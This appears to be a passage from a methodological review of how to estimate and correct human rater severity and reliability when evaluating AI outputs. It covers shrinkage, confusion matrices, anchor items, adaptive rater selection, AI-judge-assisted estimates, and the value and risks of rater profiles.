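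The number of raters also matters, because it determines how well researchers can estimate τ². In simulations based on PRISM, estimating τ² rather than knowing it raised the average squared error of the slopes by 0.2% with 1,394 raters and about 4% with 100. But in the worst of the 100 runs with 100 raters, the squared error nearly doubled.

### Pooled and clustered confusion matrices

Confusion matrices require even more data per rater than severity does. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) note in *QuMAB* that annotators in CIFAR-10H, a ten-category image dataset, gave about 200 labels each. This is only about two labels for each of a rater's 90 unknown error rates.

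*TrueLabel + Confusions* (Liu and Wang, 2012) compares three solutions: a separate matrix for each rater, as in the Dawid–Skene model; one pooled matrix for everyone; and separate matrices with shrinkage. The shrinkage adds imaginary labels. With three categories, the matrix row for each category starts as if the rater had given four correct labels and one of each wrong kind, which implies an accuracy of 4/6, or 67%. If the rater then mislabels the first two items in that category, the estimate falls to 4/8, or 50%, whereas without shrinkage it would be 0%. This method pulls each rater's estimates towards a matrix chosen in advance, while PEBS pulls them towards the average of the actual raters.

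In a simulation with three raters, using a separate matrix for each rater recovered the true labels best when there were at least 2,000 items, but accuracy fell quickly with fewer. Shrinkage kept accuracy above 90% at every sample size, even with five items, though always guessing the most common label would have been right 80% of the time. The pooled matrix did poorly even with 3,000 items because the three raters made very different errors.

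Liu and Wang then used 6,008 ratings by 148 trained judges of how relevant 48 web pages were to search queries. When they kept only five ratings per page, the average judge had fewer than two. Fitting a separate matrix for each judge suffered most from the lack of data. Shrinkage held up well, but a simple majority vote came close, and shrinkage beat it consistently only with 30 or more ratings per page. The reference labels came from a single senior judge, so the test measured agreement with that person.

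Clustering is a compromise between one pooled matrix and a separate matrix for each rater. Raters in the same cluster share a matrix, so the number of unknowns depends on the number of clusters. If 500 raters each give ten labels on a five-category scale, separate matrices contain 10,000 unknown error rates, twice the number of labels, while matrices for three clusters contain 60. *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees* (2022) recommends clustering when each cluster has many workers and learning about each individual isn't worthwhile.

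A few judgements can be enough to place a rater in a cluster. Suppose half of raters are careful and right 90% of the time, and the other half are careless and right 60% of the time. A rater who gets five known items right is careful with probability 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.6⁵) = 88%. Without the clusters, five correct answers would be compatible with any accuracy from about 48% to 100%. The extra precision comes from assuming that only two types of rater exist, and a rater who belongs to neither will be assigned the wrong confusion matrix.

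*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) reviews some models that treat all raters in a cluster as alike and others that let each rater's matrix differ from the cluster's, which adds shrinkage within clusters. Clusters also need enough members. BayesJudge, for example, could separate experts from crowd workers only with at least two experts and four crowd workers.

Modelling raters may not be worth the effort when each item has many labels. Li and colleagues compared methods on ten real datasets and found that majority voting beat most of the others, including, on average, the confusion-matrix models. They point out that crowdsourced datasets often have five or more labels per item, mostly from competent workers, so a vote can average out their errors. Confusion matrices help more when items have three or fewer labels or many workers are unreliable.

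The one method in their tests that significantly beat voting was their own, which gives each rater a single weight based on a smoothed error rate:

weight = (a + labels given) / (b + errors made)

Smoothing treats every rater as having already labelled a items and made b mistakes. With a = 10 and b = 2, a rater with five correct labels gets a weight of 15/2 = 7.5, and one with five wrong labels gets 15/7 ≈ 2.1. Without smoothing, the first rater's weight would be infinite.

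Researchers training language models have also begun to estimate rater reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) fits a confusion matrix to each person's choices between AI answers, then averages the probabilities of correct choices into one reliability score. When each person makes only a few comparisons, this score needs shrinkage as much as any other estimate.

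### Anchor outputs

Researchers can also learn more from each judgement by choosing which outputs raters see. An anchor output already has a precise quality estimate, so a low score for it is evidence that the rater is severe rather than that the output is bad. In the earlier example with a quality variance of 1, the rater's own data would get a weight of 0.33 after four ordinary outputs that nobody else had rated, and 0.50 after four anchors.

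The search judges in Liu and Wang's study worked under such a system. Their employer mixed the 48 pages into their normal work without identifying them, so the judges couldn't take special care over them.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus uses anchors on a larger scale. It contains 50,070 social media comments, all written by people, and ratings from 11,143 annotators. Its hate speech scale is based on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging 200 of them reduces the standard error to 0.07 points. Errors in the anchors' scores then hardly affect the estimate for a new rater, but measuring the anchors required at least 14,000 ratings.

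Sachdeva and Boudol used the reference comments to place AI raters on the human scale. Nine AI models answered the corpus's ten questions about each comment. In the many-facet Rasch model, the researchers fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the AI models' severities and thresholds. Each AI model's severity was therefore estimated from up to 700 answers to a common set of questions. When the researchers extended the comparison to 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, meaning that they rated the same comments as less hateful (severity had a correlation of 0.52 with an index of capability).

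The researchers also built a scale using only AI ratings of 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of .92, but placed the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart. The same score would therefore have meant different things on the two scales.

Researchers could calibrate new human raters in the same way, and the method would also work for AI outputs if they first built a set of anchors. The anchors would need to cover the whole range of quality, because researchers can't tell from mediocre answers alone whether a rater avoids the ends of the scale. They would also have to add better outputs as systems improve. If everyone who rated an anchor made the same error, the anchor's estimated position on the scale would still include that error.

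### Choosing the next rater and output

Another way to save judgements is to decide after each one, or after each small batch, what to ask next. Researchers usually choose the comparison they expect to be most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a consistency parameter a for each rater, the information that one choice gives about the quality gap between two outputs is:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

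Here p is the probability that the rater prefers the first output. Which rater is most informative depends on the pair. For two equally good outputs, p is 0.5, so a rater with a = 2 provides four times as much information as one with a = 1 (1.00 against 0.25). For outputs two points apart, the less consistent rater (a = 1) provides more, 0.105 against 0.071, because the consistent rater will almost certainly choose the better output, which reveals little about the size of the gap.

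Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method that chooses the pair and the rater together. They tested it on 42,306 comparisons derived from PRISM, with a budget of 5,000. Because most people had too few judgements to model separately, the researchers sorted them into 14 groups and estimated each group's consistency on 22 topics beforehand. They then trained reward models on the selected comparisons and used them to pick the best of two to four replies to each question. The table shows the average human score of the replies picked:

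| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and rater groups | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Rater groups only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pairs only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (random choice) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both the raters and the pairs gained 1.0 and 0.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with random choice, while choosing only the pairs did worse than random. The gains are statistically significant but small, and the budget doesn't count the judgements used to estimate the raters' consistency. The advantage over random choice was much larger in the researchers' simulations, where the method knew every rater's consistency.

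The method also favours groups whose choices fit the shared reward model. A group with different values may look inconsistent, and researchers using the method would then ask its members fewer questions and learn even less about what they want.

Rough estimates of raters' reliability may be safer to use for assigning tasks than for weighting answers. Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2014), in *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems*, found that even very inaccurate estimates greatly improved task assignment. But when they used such estimates to combine answers, performance fell quickly as the estimates got worse. Giving an unreliable worker too much weight can let one bad answer overrule several good ones, which does more harm than wasting a question on that worker.

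Choosing which models to compare based on earlier results can also distort the estimates. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot leaderboard that mostly compared the current top five of ten models. When the analysis did not account for how the pairs were chosen, intervals meant to contain the true gap between two models 90% of the time did so as little as 40% of the time.

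The remedy is to divide each result's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. A pair chosen 1% of the time then counts ten times as much per comparison as one chosen 10% of the time. This raised the lowest coverage to 88%. The method works only if every pair has some chance of being chosen, so the simulated leaderboard chose a pair at random for one comparison in ten.

With this weighting, adaptive choice did save judgements. In 200 trials of 10,000 comparisons, random choice correctly established the best model 38% of the time. Concentrating on pairs with a model that could still be the best raised this to 52%. The preferences came from a reward model, not people, so the simulation didn't test how well the method works with different raters.

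### Using AI judgements to stretch a small human sample

An adaptive system can also choose between asking a person and asking an AI model, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) suggests. A simpler design has an AI judge score every output and people score a random sample. Researchers then correct the AI average by the typical difference between the two:

estimate = average AI score for all outputs + average of (human score − AI score) in the sample

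If the AI judge averages 5.6 overall but scores 0.4 points higher than people do in the sample, the estimate is 5.2. Because this difference is subtracted, a biased AI judge need not bias the result, and human scores are needed only to estimate the difference.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a formula for the number of human judgements required. Let n* be the number that would give the desired precision without AI, N the number of outputs that the AI judge scores, and n the number that people also score. R² is the squared correlation between human scores and predictions of them from the AI scores. The two designs are equally precise when:

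1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

Solving for n gives:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Suppose a study would need n* = 200 human judgements without an AI judge, R² is 0.70 and the AI judge scores 2,000 outputs. Then n = 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) = 64.5, so 65 human judgements are enough. Having the AI judge score more outputs can't reduce n below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.70 requires a correlation of about 0.84. The AI essay markers in the first section correlated at around 0.5 with human scores, which gives an R² of 0.25. At that R², the study would need 154 human judgements, a reduction of less than a quarter.

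Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small. If they collected 65 human judgements but the true R² was 0.50, the result would be only as precise as one from 126 human judgements, not 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of R².

Researchers can reduce the number of human judgements they need a little further by collecting more of them on the outputs that AI judges predict badly. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the rest. Collecting 33 human judgements on the first half and 61 on the second, 94 in total, gives the required precision. If people scored the same share of each half, about 101 would be needed.

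Recording the AI judge's confidence also helps. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three AI models for the probability of each label instead of keeping only the most likely one. At the smaller budgets they examined, this reduced the number of human labels needed for equally accurate results by 6% to 12% for opinion in news sentences, 7% to 11% for types of protest event, and 0% to 6% for hate speech. People wrote all these texts, so the savings may differ for AI outputs.

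When Sargent and colleagues added AI judgements to the adaptively chosen comparisons in the leaderboard simulation, the share of trials that correctly established the best model rose from 52% to 74%. A reward model stood in for people, so the AI judges may have predicted its preferences better than they would predict people's. The researchers also proved that an imperfect AI judge, however good, can't fully replace human comparisons, because precision gets worse as the chance of asking people about a pair falls towards zero.

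None of these methods corrects the human raters. On average, the AI scores cancel out of the estimate:

average AI score + (average human score − average AI score) = average human score

If people overrate persuasive answers by 0.8 points, the corrected estimate for those answers will also be 0.8 points too high. Wang and Li state this limit for errors in the human reference labels. Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard and doesn't model unreliable raters.

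Differences between raters can matter more when there are fewer human judgements. If only five people provide the 65 judgements in Kim's example, the choice of raters could add more error than the formula accounts for, as in the earlier example of five raters comparing two systems. With 65 people giving one judgement each, that error would be much smaller, but researchers could not tell a severe rater from one who had received a bad output.

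## Whether prior rater profiles reduce the number of judgements needed

Shrinkage keeps a new rater's estimated severity close to the average until there are enough of their own judgements to move it. But researchers often know something about a rater in advance, such as their age, their stated values or how they scored other outputs. If this profile predicts severity, researchers can start from the predicted value instead of the average and reach the same precision with fewer judgements.

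### What a profile is worth in judgements

As in the previous section, let τ² be the variance of severity between raters and σ² the noise variance of one judgement. If a profile explains a share R² of τ², the unexplained differences in severity have variance τ²(1 − R²).

Precision is 1 divided by the error variance, and each judgement adds 1/σ² to it. Before any judgements, the precision is 1/τ² if researchers start from the average rater and 1/[τ²(1 − R²)] if they start from the profile. Let n be the number of judgements needed without the profile and m the number needed with it. The two estimates are equally precise when:

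1/τ² + n/σ² = 1/[τ²(1 − R²)] + m/σ²

Since 1/(1 − R²) − 1 = R²/(1 − R²), the saving per rater is:

n − m = (σ²/τ²) × R²/(1 − R²)

In the previous section's example, σ² was 1 and τ² was 0.25, so σ²/τ² is 4:

| Share of severity variance explained (R²) | Judgements saved per rater |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 |

A prior rater profile saves the same number of judgements at any level of precision. With an R² of 0.5, 4 judgements plus a profile give the same precision as 8 without one, and 60 plus a profile give the same precision as 64, so profiles matter most when raters give few judgements.

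The formula assumes that researchers know the quality of the outputs well enough to isolate severity, for example because the raters score anchor outputs. If nobody else has rated the outputs and their quality has a variance of 1, σ² rises from 1 to 2, and the profile with an R² of 0.5 is worth eight judgements instead of four. The profile is worth more only because each judgement now provides less information about severity. The formula also assumes that researchers have already learned how the profile relates to severity, which takes data from many earlier raters.

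### Why the saving is limited to calibration

A profile worth four judgements per rater usually saves a study far less than that, because severity is only one source of error. Suppose 50 raters each score four different outputs from one system, and researchers want to know the system's average quality. If output quality and noise each have a variance of 1:

variance of the average = 0.25/50 + (1 + 1)/200 = 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015

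A profile with an R² of 0.5 halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the total falls to 0.0125. Without the profile, 60 raters giving 240 judgements would achieve the same precision. The profile therefore saves 40 judgements, rather than the 200 that a saving of four per rater would suggest. Even a perfect profile would only make these 200 judgements as precise as 300 without one, because the remaining error comes from noise and differences between outputs, which knowing the raters better doesn't reduce.

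When every rater scores all the systems equally, severity cancels out of the comparison, so a profile that predicts severity does not reduce the number of judgements needed. Only a profile that predicts which system a rater prefers could help. Taking raters into account can also raise the estimated number of raters needed. When Pandita and colleagues tracked raters across items in the toxicity data, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20, with the average gap in label shares as the metric.

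Severity profiles are therefore useful mainly when different raters score different systems, or when researchers want to know whether a system reaches a fixed pass mark.

### Demographics

Raj tested whether the age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency of PRISM participants could replace the individual calibration in PEBS. Each of the 1,394 raters had an offset and a slope, so the six characteristics had 12 possible effects. Only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets (η² = 0.018).

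The offset is severity with the sign reversed, so the formula applies. In PRISM, σ² is 23.5², or about 552, and τ² is 115.7, which gives a ratio of 4.8. Knowing a rater's gender is worth 4.8 × 0.018/0.982 = 0.09 judgements. This figure is slightly too low because the estimated offsets are noisy, but correcting for the noise would raise it to at most about 0.16. Even if all six characteristics explained as much as gender and their shares added up, they would be worth about 0.6 of a judgement.

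In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn to predict individual ratings from demographics. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters gave 147,297 labels for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B on the texts alone, on the texts plus each rater's age, gender, race and education, and on the texts plus a number identifying the rater.

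When the same raters appeared in the training and test data, demographics improved the predictions, but each rater's identifying number improved them much more. Using both was little better than using the number alone. For raters who weren't in the training data, adding demographics to the text barely improved the predictions.

The researchers then compared raters whose combination of characteristics was unique with raters whose combination was common. The gains came mostly from the raters with unique combinations. If only one rater is a 60-year-old Asian man with a doctorate, for example, the model can use that description to identify him and learn how he rates, without learning anything about how other people like him rate.

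A study of rater profiles therefore has to test its model on raters who weren't in the training data. Overlap between training and test raters also weakens the evidence from the model by Xu and colleagues, which received each rater's identity as well as their demographics. On the toxicity data, where the model did best, 40% of the raters appeared in both the training and test data. In the other four datasets, 85% to 92% did. The model as a whole works well on some datasets, but we can't tell from these results how much of its success comes from demographics.

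### Stated and inferred values

Stated values might predict severity better than demographics because they are closer to the judgement. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked its 100 raters about their values, moral views, empathy, intellectual curiosity and familiarity with AI. It condensed the answers into three factors and combined these with ten other traits, such as education and experience of online abuse. Together, the traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits.

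These are shares of the variance in all ratings, so they understate R². For example, if severity accounted for a fifth of that variance, 2.3% of the total would be 11.5% of the variance in severity, which is worth about half a judgement at a ratio of 4. But ten traits unrelated to severity would explain about a tenth of the differences in severity between 100 people by chance. The model also had a baseline for each prompt but none for each rater, and the same omission made demographic effects in POPQUORN look far more certain than they were. The 2.3% is therefore weak evidence that the traits would help with new raters.

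In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) inferred raters' values from their past ratings instead of asking about them. One language model read some of a rater's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

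They compared these value profiles with demographics and with the past ratings themselves. Their measure was how much each kind of information reduced the model's prediction error. On the four largest of their six datasets:

- Past ratings were the most useful.
- Value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the past ratings.
- Demographics made little difference, except in a survey of political opinions, where they beat value profiles because party affiliation was so informative.

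Each profile used between two and nearly all of a rater's past ratings, with an average of about 20 to 200 depending on the dataset. A rater must therefore supply some judgements before an inferred profile can reduce the number needed. The profile loses some of the information in those judgements, but people can read and correct it. One of the four datasets contained no individual raters, because the researchers treated each value, such as a particular right or duty, as if it were a person.

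On the DICES safety ratings, sorting raters into only two groups by their value profiles kept 60% of the useful information. One group was described as highly tolerant of offensive language and the other as reacting strongly to negativity, so much of what the profiles captured may have been raters' overall severity. With four groups, the members were spread almost evenly across demographic categories, which helps explain why demographics predicted these ratings so poorly.

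### Past ratings on other tasks and dates

How much a past rating is worth depends on whether the rater's severity has stayed the same. If a rater has already given k judgements on the same task, those judgements explain a share of the variance in severity equal to:

R² = k / (k + σ²/τ²)

Putting this into the formula for the saving gives exactly k, so each old judgement replaces one new one. But suppose the severities that raters showed in the old task have a correlation of ρ with their severities in the new one. R² is then multiplied by ρ², and the saving shrinks quickly. With σ²/τ² = 4, the judgements saved are:

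| Past judgements per rater | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 17.1 | 3.8 |

If raters' past and current severity correlate at 0.7, even an unlimited number of past judgements is worth fewer than four new ones. The stability of a rater's severity therefore matters more than the number of past judgements.

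The evidence on stability over time is fairly encouraging. PEBS kept most of its advantage when Raj predicted later scores from earlier ones. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed reviewers over a longer period, using data from a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on nine criteria, including latency, speech pacing and conversation structure.

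Two of the reviewers, A and B, scored interviews from the same nine batches. B's overall scores were lower in every batch, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations and by 0.77 on average. The gap varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.015). After allowing for sampling noise, the gap's standard deviation across batches was about 0.1, so an earlier estimate of the gap would usually have removed most of the difference between the reviewers. But a correction based on the second batch, where the gap was 0.53, would have removed only about 60% of the gap in the fifth, where it was 0.90.

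The differences between criteria were much larger. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. Yet B was 2.2 percentage points less likely to report a critical failure. Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers differ most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on events, such as whether the video froze. Using B's severity on latency to correct B's scores for conversation structure would turn an error of 0.13 standard deviations into one of 1.27 in the opposite direction.

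Two reviewers are too few to estimate the correlation ρ, but the results suggest that researchers should be more willing to reuse a severity estimate a few months later than to apply it to another criterion.

### Groups of raters who make similar errors

For labels, researchers can match a new rater to a group with a known pattern of errors. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) does this for people who classify images with help from an AI model. It describes each rater by a sample of 20 labels per category and groups raters who make similar errors, such as often mistaking horses for deer. It then trains a separate AI model for each group to combine a person's label with the model's own analysis of the image.

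A new rater first labels a set of images with known answers, and the system uses these labels to choose a group. The table shows how accurate the final labels were for new raters on three datasets:

| | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-10H | Fashion-MNIST-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 83.6% | 94.0% | 66.2% |
| With one AI model for all raters | 91.8% | 91.1% | 85.4% |
| With the matched group's AI model | 98.9% | 99.3% | 87.8% |
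| With a different group's AI model | 92% | 90% | 84% |

Matching raters to a group improved accuracy on all three datasets. Assigning them to the wrong group removed the gain, and on two of the datasets accuracy was slightly lower than with no groups.

These results don't show that the groups reduced the number of judgements needed. Each new rater had to label 200 images to be matched to a group, and those labels, 20 per category, would also give a rough estimate of the rater's own confusion matrix. The groups in the two CIFAR datasets barely differed, with a separation score of 0.01 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly distinct ones. The AI model alone was about 99% accurate on CIFAR-10N, so the high final accuracy is little evidence of how well the groups described the raters. The researchers also generated the test labels from each person's estimated error rates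 instead of collecting new ones.

### Prediction accuracy and judgements saved

Most of these studies measured how well a profile predicts ratings or improves labels, which is different from how many judgements it saves:

| Study | Profile | Past ratings per new rater | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Demographics | None | Variance explained in offsets and slopes |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Demographics | None | Accuracy of predicted ratings (F1) |
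| Li and colleagues | Demographics and stated values | None | Variance explained in ratings |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Inferred values | About 20 to 200 on average | Prediction error and accuracy |
| Zhang and Esposito | Past severity | Hundreds | Stability of the gap between reviewers |
| Pitawela and colleagues | Group with similar errors | 200 for CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the final labels |

None of them measured how many judgements a profile saved. The saving Raj measured for PEBS came from shrinkage, not from prior knowledge of the rater. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) reports how much of the labelling budget researchers can save by choosing which rater labels each text. In one set of tests, several versions of the method saved only 1.0% to 2.6%, and those savings didn't come from prior profiles either.

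Researchers could test this directly by giving new raters a long series of anchor outputs and treating each rater's average error on the whole series as their true severity. They could then estimate severity from only the first few answers, with and without the profile, and count how many more answers it takes to reach the same accuracy without the profile.

### Wrong and outdated profiles

A wrong profile can be worse than none because researchers give the rater's own judgements less weight when they trust the profile. Suppose a profile with an R² of 0.5 predicts that a rater is 0.6 points harsher than average. The prediction was right last year, but after retraining the rater is exactly average. With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the unexplained variance is 0.125, so after four judgements the rater's own data get a weight of:

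0.125 / (0.125 + 1/4) = 1/3

The other two-thirds of the weight goes to the profile, so the rater appears 0.4 points too harsh on average, and the correction adds 0.4 points to every score they give. Including noise, the typical error in the severity estimate is 0.43 points, compared with 0.25 if researchers had ignored the profile. The 0.4-point bias shrinks slowly, to 0.2 points after 16 judgements and 0.07 after 64.

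An unsound profile is hard to detect from one rater. After four anchor outputs, the gap between the predicted and observed severity has a standard deviation of √(0.125 + 0.25) = 0.61 even when the profile is sound, so a gap of 0.6 is unremarkable.

Checking many raters together works much better. Researchers can plot each rater's severity on the anchors against the severity that the profile predicted. The slope should be about 1 if the profile still works and about 0 if it has become useless. With 50 raters and four anchors each, the standard error is about 0.28 when the true slope is 0, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. The anchor judgements also help to calibrate the raters.

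Zhang and Esposito recommend having two raters score part of every batch and at least one rater work on every batch. If the gap between two raters changes, an old estimate is out of date, but the gap doesn't show which rater changed. If both become harsher by the same amount, the gap stays the same. Anchors can be used to detect a shared change as long as the raters don't recognise them.

### Objections to profiling raters

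One objection is that demographic profiles treat people as typical members of a group. In PRISM, gender explains 1.8% of the variance. If men and women were equally numerous, their average offsets would be about 3 points apart on the 100-point scale, but offsets within each gender would still have a standard deviation of almost 11 points. Correcting for gender would therefore move many raters in the wrong direction. A defender could reply that shrinkage towards the overall average also misjudges individuals and that a few judgements soon outweigh a weak profile, but a profile that weak adds little.

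A more serious problem arises when a group's ratings differ for a good reason. If people targeted by a kind of insult rate it as more harmful, a correction based on their group would remove the view that perspectivists want to keep. Researchers can reduce this risk by estimating each rater's severity only from that rater's own judgements of outputs with verified answers, and by reporting group differences on contested outputs without correcting them.

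Profiles can also affect who gets work. If a platform gives fewer tasks to raters it considers unreliable, those raters have fewer chances to show that the profile is wrong. Platforms could reserve some tasks for random assignment and discard profiles after a fixed period. Raters should be able to see and challenge an estimate that affects their pay.

Value profiles also raise a privacy concern because, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, they are guesses about beliefs that people may not want to reveal. The guesses can also be wrong, since different values can lead to the same ratings. The researchers suggest letting people write their own profiles or correct the inferred ones, and profiling groups instead of individuals. They also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by characteristics they didn't choose. However, raters may describe themselves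 as they would like to be, and none of these studies tested whether edited profiles still predict ratings.

Removing names from demographic profiles doesn't always make them anonymous. Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education were sometimes enough to single out one rater in a dataset. A platform that only needs to calibrate scores could store each rater's severity estimate for each task, with its uncertainty and date, and no demographics. This is less intrusive and probably more useful, although severity on political or religious topics can still reveal a rater's views. Sorensen and colleagues point out that researchers may still need demographics to check whether a system works equally well for different groups. Researchers could store those demographics separately from the data used to correct individual raters.
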